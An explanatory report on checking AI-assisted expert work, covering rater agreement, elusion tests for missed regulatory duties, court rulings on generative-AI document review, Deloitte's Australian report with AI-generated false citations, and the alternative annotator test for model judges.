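*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a study of news reporting, also tested human agreement before it scored a model. It describes how Forum AI turns experts' reasoning into written standards and then builds automated judges that apply them. Forum AI was behind the study, so it was evaluating its own method.

The process starts with interviews in which senior experts assess actual AI answers and explain what they noticed. A small internal team looks for steps that recur across the interviews and drafts rules from them. Raters choose a category for each item and can write down their reasons. When they disagree, a senior expert settles the item. The team looks for patterns in the disagreements, because repeated conflict over one rule often means its wording is unclear. Once the team has finished revising the rules, it freezes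 them. After that, it may adjust the automated judge to fit the experts' labels but may not change the rules to suit the judge.

The rule for state-controlled news outlets shows how specific the wording becomes. Raters flag an outlet if the state compromises its editorial independence, but not for government funding alone, so they flag RT and Xinhua but not the BBC. Without that distinction, two experts could agree on every fact about the BBC and still label it differently.

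Two experts who hadn't helped to write the rules then applied them independently to new items.

| Question | Krippendorff's alpha on test items | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Which of six types of source is this? | 0.83 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Is the outlet state-controlled? | 0.69 | 0.52–0.83 |
| Is the answer neutral? | 0.72 | 0.60–0.83 |
| Does it lean left, right or neither? | 0.65 | 0.51–0.78 |

The first three results pass Forum AI's preset minimum of 0.67, although the intervals for state control and neutrality extend well below it. State-controlled outlets were rare in the test, so a few disagreements had a large effect. The result for political lean is below the minimum.

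These figures are much better than Mao's 0.17, but they don't show how much the rules contributed, because the study had no group of experts working without them. Identifying a source as a newspaper or a scholarly article is also easier than judging whether research has answered a question.

*Observational Equivalence* reports a more direct comparison. Three political scientists labelled texts by whether they discussed an adversary's domestic politics, and their agreement (alpha) was about 0.27. After they wrote clearer definitions, with rules on what to include and how to treat mixed cases, they labelled the same texts again and alpha rose to about 0.64. The coders were also the researchers, so some of that gain could come from knowing the texts and each other's views. But most of the recent models improved too, and they had no memory of the first round. Two small models did worse with the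 longer instructions.

### Agreement from an easier question

Rules can also raise agreement by replacing the question with an easier one. Instead of asking whether a provider has dealt adequately with bias in its data, a ministry could ask whether the file contains a section on bias. Lawyers would agree almost perfectly, and SafeRoute would pass, as would any provider that described a serious problem and did nothing about it. Telling raters to mark every unclear case as non-compliant would also raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

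Goldfarb and colleagues face a mild form of this problem. Their experts agree well on the type of each source, and a formula turns these labels into a quality score for the whole answer. The automated judge had an F1 score of 0.81 against the experts on source type, but a rank correlation with them of only 0.37 on how well each answer was sourced overall. Averages vary less between answers than individual sources do, which can lower a correlation. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat agreement on source type as agreement on quality.

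The study's method for handling deeper disagreements also produces cleaner labels than the experts' views justify. When experts differ for reasons that no rule can resolve, which the study calls "reasonable pluralism", a larger group considers the item and takes a majority vote if it can't agree. The researchers acknowledge that a single label can hide meaningful ambiguity, and they plan to mark such cases in future.

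A rating rule can settle a legal dispute without anyone noticing. If a ministry had told its raters to give no more than a 2 whenever a file disclosed a gap in the data but reported no test of the remedy, the three SafeRoute annotators would probably have agreed. But the rule depends on one interpretation of what Article 10 requires, and high agreement would show only that lawyers can follow the rule.

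One safeguard is to have lawyers who haven't seen the rules answer the original question on a random sample of files. If the rules pass many files that these lawyers fail, the rules have produced agreement without answering the question the ministry needed to answer.

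## Finding the obligations a model left out

The AIReg-Bench annotators read every excerpt they scored. But when a model searches thousands of clauses for duties, experts usually read only the clauses it flags, so they can measure its precision but not its recall, because they don't see the duties it missed.

*EURO-5K* (2026), a study of models that extract reporting duties from EU law, outlines a workflow in which no expert looks for duties the model missed, though it acknowledges that some remain undetected. The model attaches a confidence score to each candidate duty it identifies. Candidates above a threshold go provisionally onto the list, and experts review the less certain ones. Precision is 85% to 87%, so most of the candidates are real duties.

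The law firm Simmons & Simmons says in the *Case study* of its registers of regulatory duties that its lawyers check all the model's outputs. Even a full check of the outputs doesn't find the duties the model missed, because they aren't there to check.

Developers can also lower the model's confidence threshold so that it reports more of its doubtful findings. *ComplianceNLP* (2026) describes a system that looks for gaps in compliance with financial rules and uses a threshold of 0.45 in deployment. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision, but it doesn't show how many obligations the model still misses.

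### What a recall of 100% can mean

RegAnaCheck is a system that works out which articles of a regulation apply to a software product. According to OwnYourAI's *RegAnaCheck*, a summary by an AI consultancy, the system missed none of the applicable articles in three EU regulations (100% recall) and reduced the scope of experts' analysis by 33% on average. The regulations were EMIR, which covers derivatives markets, CSDR, which covers securities depositories, and the GDPR, which covers data protection.

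The system first identifies obligations in each article and compares them with a description of the product. Experts then name product functions that are out of scope, and the model uses this feedback to remove more articles. Subject experts also prepared the reference labels for the test. OwnYourAI doesn't report how many experts there were, whether they had seen the system's output, or how many articles or duties the reference set contained.

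Without those numbers, readers can't easily tell how much the 100% means. A program that flagged every article would also have perfect recall, so the achievement is discarding text without losing anything that applies. If the 33% means a third of the articles, a program that discarded a third at random would keep every applicable article about 30% of the time if there were three, and almost never if there were 20.

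Even 20 articles would be a small test, because a system that finds 86% of applicable articles in the long run would find all 20 about 5% of the time. The result also depends on the product's role. The GDPR test treated the product as a data processor, which handles data on another organisation's behalf and has different duties from the organisation that decides how to use the data.

OwnYourAI describes "Regulatory Obligation Recall" as a count of applicable articles, but one article can contain many duties. Article 28 of the GDPR, for example, sets rules for processors' contracts and requires processors to get permission before hiring subcontractors. A system that flagged the article for its contract rules but missed the permission rule would still score 100% by article. The omission matters more if experts see only the duties the system extracted than if they read the whole article.

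The GDPR has 99 articles. *From Regulation to Requirements* (Nair and Anish, 2026) divides it into 398 clauses. For *LLM-assisted Extraction of Regulatory Requirements*, Abualhaija, Ceci and colleagues (2025) worked with legal experts to extract a list of 108 items. A recall of 90% would mean something different for each of these lists.

Nair and Anish ran their pipeline on every clause of the GDPR and on all 574 clauses of the AI Act. Experts could use this complete set to measure recall. Human evaluators rated the derived requirements 4.60 and 4.45 out of 5 for completeness and 3.74 and 3.54 for correctness, but these ratings don't show how many clauses the pipeline wrongly left out.

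### Estimating omissions from a sample

When a regulation is too long to label in full, experts can read a random sample of the clauses the model rejected. Lawyers who review documents for litigation call this an elusion test. The elusion rate is the share of rejected items that the model should have kept.

Suppose a model reviews 10,000 clauses, each containing at most one duty, and flags 600 as containing one. An expert reads all 600 and finds that 80% of the flags are right. She then reads a random sample of 300 from the other 9,400 clauses and finds three duties.

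| | Flagged clauses | Unflagged clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 600 | 9,400 |
| Read by the expert | 600 | 300 |
| Duties she found | 480 | 3 |
| Estimated duties in all | 480 | 94 |

Three duties in 300 clauses is an elusion rate of 1%, or about 94 omissions among the 9,400. The estimated recall is therefore

recall = 480 / (480 + 94) ≈ 84%

This estimate is much less certain than the 80% precision, which comes from reading every flagged clause. Each duty in the sample represents about 31 in the unflagged text. The estimate would have been 88% if the sample had happened to contain two duties, and 79% if it had contained four.

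The exact 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate is about 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 19 to 272 omissions, so recall could be from about 64% to 96%. A ministry might accept a list with 96% of the duties and reject one with 64%, and it can't determine from this sample which one it has.

Finding no duties in the sample would not prove that the list was complete. If a share p of the unflagged clauses contain duties, the chance that a sample of n clauses includes none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with an empty result:

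(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the expert reads 300 unflagged clauses and finds no duties, the upper limit is 3 / 300, or 1%, which again allows up to 94 omissions. She could then say with 95% confidence that recall is at least about 84%. To claim recall of at least 90%, she would need to read about 530 unflagged clauses without finding a duty, and to claim at least 95% recall, about 1,100.

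These calculations assume that the expert recognises every duty she reads. She may be less alert if she knows that the model rejected every clause in the sample. If she noticed only two of every three duties, the three she found would imply about 141 omissions, and estimated recall would fall from 84% to 77%. Mixing flagged clauses into the sample and hiding the model's decisions would keep her from knowing which clauses it rejected.

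### Elusion tests in court

In US civil litigation, each side has to give the other the documents that respond to its requests. A company may have to search millions of files, so for over a decade lawyers have used software that learns from their decisions on a sample and ranks the remaining documents. They call this technology-assisted review, or TAR. Generative models can now classify documents as responsive or not on their own.

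As late as January 2026, Winston Taylor's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) found no authority declaring it reasonable to use generative AI in place of lawyers' review. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and Tesla had already planned for this use in the proposed *Second Stipulated Order* (2025) they filed in the Northern District of California. Before using generative AI this way, they would confer on "a statistically sound methodology to determine the recall rate".

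In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in the same district, the court considered whether one side could force the other to disclose its error rates. LinkedIn narrowed the documents with 25 search strings, then used a tool called Relativity aiR to make the final decisions on which were responsive. People checked samples of each type of decision. The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates, and Judge Laurel Beeler refused the request on 30 June 2026. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) explains that LinkedIn had already met the disclosure terms the parties had agreed, and that the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in the documents it produced.

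Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) calls this the right result, because the court applied the rules that already governed TAR. Those rules prevent expensive disputes about method when nothing has gone wrong. But an elusion estimate is the most direct evidence of missing documents. Without one, the plaintiffs would have to prove the deficiency some other way, for example with a relevant LinkedIn email obtained from someone else. A ministry that buys a list of duties from a supplier would be in a similar position unless its contract required an elusion test.

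ComplexDiscovery notes that the order binds no other court. Two days later, another judge in the district took a different approach in *FTC v. Uber*. After the Federal Trade Commission objected to the scope of Uber's production, he ordered the company to hand over a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive. According to Berman and colleagues, the sample would give insight into how Uber had trained its software. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* reports that in a 2025 case, the court let Uber review samples of plaintiffs' social media activity and negotiate over disputed decisions on what was responsive.

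Parties to a lawsuit can also agree to measure omissions. In July 2026, authors suing the AI company Cerebras over its training data agreed with the company on a protocol for any use of generative AI in document review. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists its terms. The party using AI must check a sample of the excluded documents, large enough for 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points. The parties expect no more than 3% of the excluded documents to be relevant (the "elusion rate"). If the rate is higher, they must confer and take corrective measures, as the litigator Kelly Twigger explains in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*.

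The usual formula for that sample size is

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² ≈ 2,400

A five-point margin, which Twigger says is common in TAR, requires a sample of only about 385 documents. The formula assumes that half of the excluded documents are responsive, the rate that requires the largest sample. When the true rate is near 3%, a sample of 2,400 estimates it to within about 0.7 points.

The 3% limit can allow low recall when responsive documents are rare. In the example of 10,000 clauses, an elusion rate of 3% would mean 282 omissions and a recall of 63%. If the model had correctly flagged 5,000 items and rejected the same 9,400, the same rate would give a recall of about 95%. The Cerebras protocol sensibly requires the parties to report recall as well. Twigger notes that lawyers have generally treated a recall of 70% to 80% as defensible, which would be too low for a firm's list of legal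 duties.

An elusion test also covers only the documents that reached the model. In *Schulte*, the plaintiffs objected that LinkedIn's search strings would remove responsive documents before the AI review began. If search terms keep 80% of the responsive documents and the model finds 85% of those, overall recall is 0.80 × 0.85, or 68%. A sample of the model's rejections would not reveal the 20% that the search terms removed.

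Judge Beeler allowed the search strings because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that they were too narrow, and because processing everything would have been too expensive. She told the parties to discuss the strings and let the plaintiffs return to court if the parties couldn't agree, according to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery* (2026). The Cerebras protocol requires a separate sample of the documents that match no search term. A ministry that uses keywords to shorten a regulation before a model reads it would likewise need to sample the text that matches no keyword.

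### Duties too rare for a random sample

A random sample estimates how many duties are missing, but it is a poor way to find a particular one. If the model missed five duties whose breach could lead a firm to lose its licence, a sample of 300 from the 9,400 unflagged clauses would have only about a 15% chance of including any of them. Missing all five would lower recall by less than one percentage point, so reviewers could not detect the problem even from a very accurate recall figure.

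A duty may appear only once in a document, so the transport department's sample-size rule, which relies on consultation themes recurring in many responses, doesn't help find missing obligations. For example, Article 33 of the GDPR is mostly about the data controller's reports to the regulator, but one sentence requires a processor to notify the controller of a breach "without undue delay".

To find obligations a model left out, experts need to decide which omissions would do the most damage and search for those directly. They can start with the penalty provisions, which in the GDPR list the articles whose breach can bring the highest fines, and check that the model's list covers each one. They can also search the text the model didn't flag for phrases such as "immediately" or "shall not", and follow cross-references into annexes and definitions. Before opening the model's list, an expert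 who knows the sector can write down the duties she expects it to include.

These searches find only the kinds of duty that someone thought to look for, so they can't replace the random sample. Like the spot checks of the governance map, they also don't give a fair estimate of how common omissions are. The expert should therefore add the duties she finds this way to the list but leave them out of the elusion rate.

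Under the proposed order in the Tesla case, a party similarly may not withhold a document it knows is relevant just because its electronic search failed to find it.

### When the filter and the experts want different things

Models omit some material because they apply a different standard of relevance. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, 2026) compared the ratings that two early-career researchers and the models gave each of 280 papers on how food systems become more sustainable. The ratings ranged from one star (broadly relevant) to three (highly relevant, sound and original).

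| Raters | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| The two researchers | 0.310 |
| First researcher and ChatGPT | −0.008 |
| Second researcher and Claude | 0.172 |

The researchers then agreed on the 31 papers they considered most relevant, and Claude's ratings produced a second list of 31. Only six papers were on both lists. Two random lists of 31 from the 280 papers would share between three and four on average, and six or more about one time in nine. If the team had used Claude to cut the collection to 31 papers, it would have lost 25 of the 31 it considered most relevant.

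These results don't show that Claude's choices were worse. A kappa of 0.31 is low, and two other researchers might have chosen a different 31. The study reports only two of the four possible pairings of researcher and model, so it can't separate a model's habits from those of the person it was compared with. The researchers also sometimes relied on AI-written summaries of the papers without reading further, so their ratings weren't fully independent of the models.

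The choice of papers nevertheless changed the result. Lahlou and colleagues gave Claude each list with the same prompt for a literature review. The review based on Claude's list was mainstream and technocratic, while the one based on the researchers' list was critical and discussed power. Both looked competent at first, and a reader who saw only one would have had no reason to suspect that different papers would produce a different review.

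A ministry could have the same problem if it asked a model to discard clauses that are "not relevant" to small firms. The model might keep clauses that mention small firms and drop a general licensing rule that also applies to them. Whoever reads the elusion sample would need to know how small firms operate, because a reader who applied the same narrow test of relevance would miss the same clauses. When experts disagree as much as these two researchers did, the elusion rate will also depend on who reads the sample. Having two people read it separately would show how much the rate varies between them.

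In the study, Claude's review of the researchers' 31 papers also left out 11 of them. Anyone could catch this by comparing the review with the list of papers. Comparing a summary of a regulation's duties with the full register would likewise show whether any were missing.

Omissions are harder to detect when the missing material never entered the collection. Lahlou and colleagues call this "bias of ignorance", because nobody gets to judge whether the material is relevant. They found that their own search had missed an important paper, and no sample of the 280 could have revealed it. In a regulation, the equivalent might be an annex in a separate file that nobody gave to the model. To find such gaps, experts have to compare the files the model received with the official table of contents, and the model's list of duties with one that somebody compiled independently.

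## Government reports and rule reviews in which the check failed

In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) published a report that cited books and articles that did not exist. The consulting firm Deloitte had prepared the report, partly with AI tools. Staff at both organisations had looked over the footnotes before publication, and the letters and emails they exchanged are now public, so readers can see what each side checked.

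### A report with invented sources

The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises people on income support who don't meet requirements such as applying for jobs. An IT system applies many of the penalties automatically. In December 2024 the department hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to assess whether the system followed legislation and policy. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) could not assure the department that it did. For example, nobody had consistently linked the system's more than 370 business rules to the law.

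Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the press to the false references, according to Fortune (2025). On 22 August 2025 a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* put questions to the department and the firm. Files released by DEWR (2025) contain those questions and a later check of the footnotes by the department's staff. These are some of the errors:

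| What the report cited | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| A 2021 book by Lisa Burton Crawford on the welfare agency Centrelink, in six footnotes | Crawford confirmed that the book doesn't exist |
| A 2012 article by Carolyn Adams on social security | The department concluded that it doesn't exist |
| A 2024 article by Terry Carney | The article exists, but under a different title |
| A speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry" on 15 September 2014 | The corrected report cites a speech by Justice Melissa Perry on that date, with a different title and venue |
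| Words of "Justice Davis" in paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order | The order has no such words and no such paragraphs, and the judge's name is Davies |

The court order came from *Amato v Commonwealth*, a well-known test case on "robodebt", an unlawful scheme that automated the recovery of welfare debts. Because the report was about another automated welfare system, readers would not expect it to contain a false quotation from such a case.

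The department's staff flagged about a third of roughly 140 footnote entries in the final report. Many of the faults were small, such as a misspelt name or a wrong year, but in about 20 cases the staff couldn't find the source as cited.

In its first letter, on 22 August, Deloitte said that the errors were limited to the footnotes and the reference list. It also drafted a press statement that day saying that the content of each article referenced was accurate. That could not be true of every reference, because at least one was to a book that doesn't exist. Five days later the journalist asked about the *Amato* quotation, which Deloitte had used in its summary of the case.

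### What Deloitte disclosed, and when

DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use a tool based on ChatGPT to analyse the IT system's code. In a letter of 2 September, released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte disclosed that shortly before delivery its staff had also used ChatGPT and the firm's own tool, MyAssist, to shorten the summary of *Amato* and to complete and format citations. Deloitte accepted that the tools had produced false citations. It said staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

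The letter also claimed that DEWR already knew the cause. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, disputed this six days later, writing that Deloitte had described the errors as poorly transcribed references and had never attributed them to AI (DEWR, 2025). She asked for the last instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11. A spokesperson later confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded over A$97,000, or about 22% of the contract.

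The department put a corrected report online on 3 October. The report's methodology section now mentions generative AI, but only for the code analysis that DEWR had approved, which had caused no known errors. Neither that section nor the note on corrections mentions that AI tools were also used on the citations, where they did cause errors.

In a notice, DEWR (2025) described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", although Deloitte had also rewritten the summary of *Amato*. The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026, and its web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), says only that the new version addresses "identified corrections".

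### What remains unknown about the firm's review

Deloitte says its Chief Risk Officer directed an independent review of the report. The letter announcing the result lists what changed but doesn't explain how the false sources got in or who missed them. An unnamed source in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of an *Australian Financial Review* article, said the review linked the problems to human error. That is compatible with Deloitte's letter to the finance department, since accepting a tool's invented citation is also a human error.

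Deloitte has given two accounts of the original check that are hard to reconcile. In September the firm said staff had reviewed the AI output in accordance with its training and policies. In October its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, wrote to the department to apologise and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Perhaps someone did look at the citations, but not in the way the firm's rules required.

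It is also unclear how a formatting task produced a new book. Deloitte says that staff gave the tool the draft citations and a complete source list, so either the tool added the book or the book was already in that material. Two web addresses in the original report end with a fragment of a site name followed by "+2" or "+10". These endings resemble the source labels that ChatGPT attaches to answers based on a web search. They suggest, but don't prove, that someone copied references from a chatbot's answer, which would go beyond formatting.

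By December 2025, individuals had faced consequences, but few details are available. Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), another copy of an *Australian Financial Review* article, cites an unnamed source who said the responsible partner was retiring from the firm. The department's secretary told senators she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff, but she didn't know how many. The finance department was still investigating whether the firm had broken the code of conduct for government suppliers.

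### Whether the findings survive

Deloitte and DEWR both maintain that the errors don't affect the findings or recommendations. They are probably right about the findings on the IT system, which Deloitte based on the code, the department's documents and interviews with its officials. An invented law book doesn't affect whether 370 business rules can be traced to legislation.

The academic sources supported other parts of the report, including its account of why traceability matters in law and at least one recommendation. Deloitte cited Carney's article to support a new strategy of developing the IT system from separate modules. The journalist objected that Carney argues against "excessive restricted conditionality". Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic", because a modular system would make it easier to bring in human assessment. That may be a good argument for the recommendation,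 but Deloitte's reply doesn't cite a passage where Carney makes it.

The replacement references are the best evidence that some claims never had a source, because a writer who had relied on a particular passage could have named it. The six footnotes to Crawford's supposed book gave six different page ranges. Deloitte first proposed to replace all six with the same chapter from a real book, without page numbers. It offered to replace an article on social security attributed to Adams with one she had written on the structure of Australia's information commissioner's office.

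In the corrected report, the first of the six footnotes lists five works where there had been one. According to Infinity Compliance's *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*, Rudge concluded from such replacements that the original claims were not based on any particular source. The reviewers who rewrote the footnote also missed that it dates one of the five works to 2001, although the work comes from the proceedings of a 2021 conference.

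### Why the first readers missed it

An official at DEWR checked the footnotes three days before the report's final date. She sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. The invented books weren't on the list, because their footnotes had no links to test.

Those footnotes otherwise looked right. Crawford is a real legal scholar, the publisher is a real law publisher, and the title suits her field. An editor reads a report for its argument and takes a footnote as a sign that the author has done the research. Page numbers strengthen that impression because they suggest that someone consulted the book. A reader can see a broken link or a missing page number on the page, but has to search for a book to discover that it doesn't exist. A model's false references also lack the gaps and flaws that would normally make an editor suspicious.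 The dermatology experiment found that people can misjudge even the sources they do consult.

Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors* describes an emeritus professor who was listed as co-author of a nonexistent article in a Deloitte report for Newfoundland and Labrador that cost nearly C$1.6 million. The case suggests that scholars are best placed to notice false citations of their own work, because they know what they have written. Sending a draft to a few of the scholars it cites is an easy way to test it. This works only for living authors who reply, and it spares the government a correction only if done before publication.

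### Four checks on a source

Checking a reference involves four separate questions, and a "yes" to one doesn't answer the next.

| Question | Failure in the Deloitte report | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Crawford's book on Centrelink | Look up author, title and year together in catalogues and registers |
| Is the passage in it? | The words attributed to Justice Davies | Search the full text for a quotation, if the text is available |
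| Does the passage support the claim? | Disputed for Carney's article | Point out likely mismatches for a person to judge |
| Is the source still in force? | A risk management policy cited as of July 2014, though last updated in November 2022 | Compare dates and versions with an official register |

The first check, whether a cited source exists, is the easiest to automate. The lookup has to use a real catalogue, because a language model answering from memory may confirm that an invented book exists. Software will also flag some genuine sources, such as Carney's article, which was cited under the wrong title, and a person then has to find out what the author meant to cite. The lookup can't confirm interview notes or unpublished files, because they aren't in any catalogue.

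A search for exact words would have exposed the *Amato* quotation in seconds. It would also have shown that a second quotation, which Deloitte placed in paragraph 30, is in paragraph 9. A paraphrase is harder to check because its wording need not match the source, so the writer should record the passage it is based on.

Someone who knows the subject still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim. A model can compare the two and list doubtful cases, but its approval is weak evidence, especially if it helped write the report. That person has to consider what the source's author was arguing and whether a qualification a page later changes the meaning.

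Software can usually determine from a register of legislation whether an Act is in force. Guidance and court decisions need more care, because a later document may change their effect without replacing them. Sometimes an old version is the right one to cite. For example, a report on what the government required in 2018 should cite the policy that applied then.

In its own check, DEWR mostly looked at whether each source existed, and it was inconsistent even on that. Staff marked one of Carney's articles "Accurate" in two places, although the footnotes cited it as appearing in two different journals. They marked a 2017 report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman wrong in three footnotes because it was number 2 of that year, not number 3, then accepted the same mistake in two others. They also accepted one of the two web addresses with the stray "+2". Listing and checking each source once would have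 prevented most of these contradictions and left more time to check the passages.

### Housing and consumer-finance rules in the United States

When a model reviews existing regulations, its sources are usually genuine, and the danger is that it misreads them. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2025 on a tool built by the US DOGE Service, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit. The tool compared federal regulations with the statutes behind them and picked out the regulations that the law no longer required. According to an internal presentation, it had completed decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in under two weeks, and had written all of the deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

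*Wired* reported in April that HUD staff received the model's recommendations in a spreadsheet and had to justify any objections. Under that arrangement, a reviewer who runs out of time in effect accepts the recommendation. Requiring extra work only for rejections also discourages them, as the experiment with company emissions figures showed. To review 1,083 sections in ten working days, the department would have had to decide on more than 100 a day, comparing a regulation with a statute each time.

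One HUD employee told the *Post* that the tool had misread the law in several places and faulted regulations whose wording was correct. A catalogue lookup would not catch these errors, because the law and the regulations both exist and the model may quote them accurately. The employee's account shows that such errors occurred but not how common they were. The White House replied that it had not approved any single plan and that the work was at an early stage. HUD said the tool was meant to add to its staff's judgement, not replace it, but whether it did so depends on how many of the sections staff had time to read.

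### What a signature is worth

A reviewer who signs off a document accepts responsibility for it, but her signature is evidence of its accuracy only if she was able to check it. DEWR's timetable gave staff until the end of the next day to comment on the final report. Reading the cited passages would have taken one person about 23 hours, at ten minutes for each of the 140 entries. The official who tested the links did what the time allowed, and it would be unfair to treat her list as approval of the sources.

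She also lacked some of the records. Deloitte cited interviews by code number and said it held them on file. In the later check, DEWR's staff marked such footnotes "Accurate" and noted that the interviews weren't publicly available. Nothing in the released file indicates that anyone opened the interview records, so "Not checked" would have been a more useful entry.

Deloitte had the source list, the tools' output and months to prepare the report, so it bears most of the responsibility for the citations. Yet its corrected report says that the firm has "not attempted to verify these sources independently" unless otherwise noted. Consultants use such disclaimers routinely, and this one may refer only to whether the sources' contents are true. But it leaves unclear whether anyone has confirmed that the cited works say what the report claims.

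A sign-off should list the checks it covers. One person might confirm that all the sources exist, and another might confirm that 30 passages support the claims made from them. The record for each citation could include a saved copy of the source, the passage relied on, the reviewer's name and the time of each check. The firm would also need to keep the prompts, the model's output, and copies of the source list from before and after the model processed it.

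With those records, Deloitte could have established whether Crawford's book came from the tool or was already in the draft. They would also show if a check was only a formality, such as 140 approvals in ten minutes. They can't prove that a reviewer understood what she read, because she could leave a document open for an hour while doing something else.

Deloitte's review faulted DEWR on the same point. It found no records of human decisions where the law required an official to exercise discretion, and the department had to reconstruct individual cases from the IT system.

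In October 2025 the finance department asked Deloitte how it knew that similar errors hadn't occurred in its other work for the government. A firm that logs its use of AI can search for every report whose citations went through the same tools. Without logs, it has to recheck all its reports or rely on its staff's memories.

After the Newfoundland case, Canada's federal employment department said that all its contracts include conditions on how suppliers may use AI. The department can enforce these conditions only if it finds out what a supplier did. In the Australian case, DEWR appears to have learned about the AI-formatted citations indirectly, from a letter that Deloitte sent to another department.

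## Testing a model against a panel and correcting its totals

A reviewer's sign-off covers only the items she read. When a model labels thousands of documents that nobody will read, a department has to decide whether the model can stand in for one of its reviewers and whether to publish the model's totals.

These decisions need different evidence. A model can be as accurate as a typical reviewer and still make most of its mistakes in one direction, which makes its totals too high or too low. A poor model can also produce an accurate total by luck, as in the opening example, where the model's misses and false alarms cancelled out.

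### Leaving out one expert at a time

For the first decision, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs no answer key. At least three experts label the same random sample of items, and the model labels it too. The test then has five steps:

1. Leave one expert out of the panel.
2. For each item, count how many of the remaining experts gave the same label as the model, and how many gave the same label as the expert left out. Whichever has more matches is closer to the panel, and the two can tie.
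3. Calculate the share of items on which the model was at least as close as the expert, and the share on which the expert was at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both shares.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the expert's share, because experts cost more than models. If the model's share is significantly larger than what is left, the model wins against that expert.
5. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests at once. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the panel.

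Suppose three lawyers label 100 clauses, and the model and lawyer A are each compared with the other two lawyers. The model and A tie on 80 clauses, the model is closer to the other two lawyers' labels on eight, and A is closer on 12. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 0.88 and A's is 0.92. A did slightly better, but an allowance of 0.2 reduces her share to 0.72, and the model wins clearly (p ≈ 0.0003). With an allowance of 0.1, the model doesn't win (p ≈ 0.09).

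Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. When they varied the allowance for four models on ten datasets, nearly all the models passed above 0.3 and nearly all failed below 0.05, so a team that sets the allowance after seeing the results can often choose whether a model passes. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that researchers can justify, and mention how serious mistakes would be as one consideration. Mistakes in a list of legal duties can be serious, which is a reason to set the allowance well below 0.2.

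The number of items needed also depends on the allowance. The t-test in step 4 needs at least 30 items. With an allowance of 0.2, the best model for each dataset usually began to pass with fewer than 100 items, and in half of the datasets with fewer than 50. With an allowance of 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150 items, and on three datasets it didn't pass however many items the experts labelled.

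Rare labels cause a more serious problem. Suppose 10 of the 100 clauses contain a duty, the three lawyers agree on all of them, and the model marks nothing. The model is further from the panel than each lawyer on 10 clauses and ties on 90. With an allowance of 0.2, it still wins against all three lawyers and passes the test.

Something similar happened in one of the real datasets, where experts rated the factual consistency of summaries from 1 to 5 and gave a 5 in 89% of cases. The small model Mistral 7B also gave mostly 5s and passed the test on this question, although its overall ratings of the summaries had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rarer labels more weight, which a ministry looking for duties would need.

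They also recommend testing a model on each question separately. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed the test for questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. These were 2024 models, so this difference between questions matters more than the exact scores.

### When the panel is poor

The panel takes the place of an answer key, so its faults affect the result. If vague instructions make the experts disagree, the remaining experts give no consistent standard, and even a good model will often fail. Such a failure can be a useful sign that the instructions need fixing first.

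A model can also pass because its panel is weak. In simulations by Calderon and colleagues, a model that made far fewer random errors than its panel passed with no allowance. Passing is even easier when unreliable annotators choose from many categories, because neither the model nor the person left out tends to match anyone, and the test counts a tie in the model's favour. The remedy is to report how well the panel members agree and, if they agree poorly, to use a small allowance and more items. The two raters who labelled the astronomy questions, for example, had a kappa of 0.17, and agreement that low would be a poor basis for replacing a person with a model.

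Some departments have only one lawyer who knows the subject. Her labels can then serve as the standard, and the department compares how closely the model and less specialised colleagues match them. The result depends even more on which colleagues are chosen, since almost any model could look good against weak ones.

In large exercises such as AIReg-Bench, the same three people rarely label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the method to such panels. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws several human labels for each and replaces one with the model's. The model passes if agreement in the mixed panels is not meaningfully lower than in the all-human ones. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Models passed in about half of the real setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

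### A fourth member for a panel of three

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) also added models to expert panels, but reversed the burden of proof. Seven specialists in Johannesburg assessed 24 papers on whether a virus similar to one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. Three of them answered a questionnaire on each paper without seeing the models' answers. Each questionnaire typically took more than two hours.

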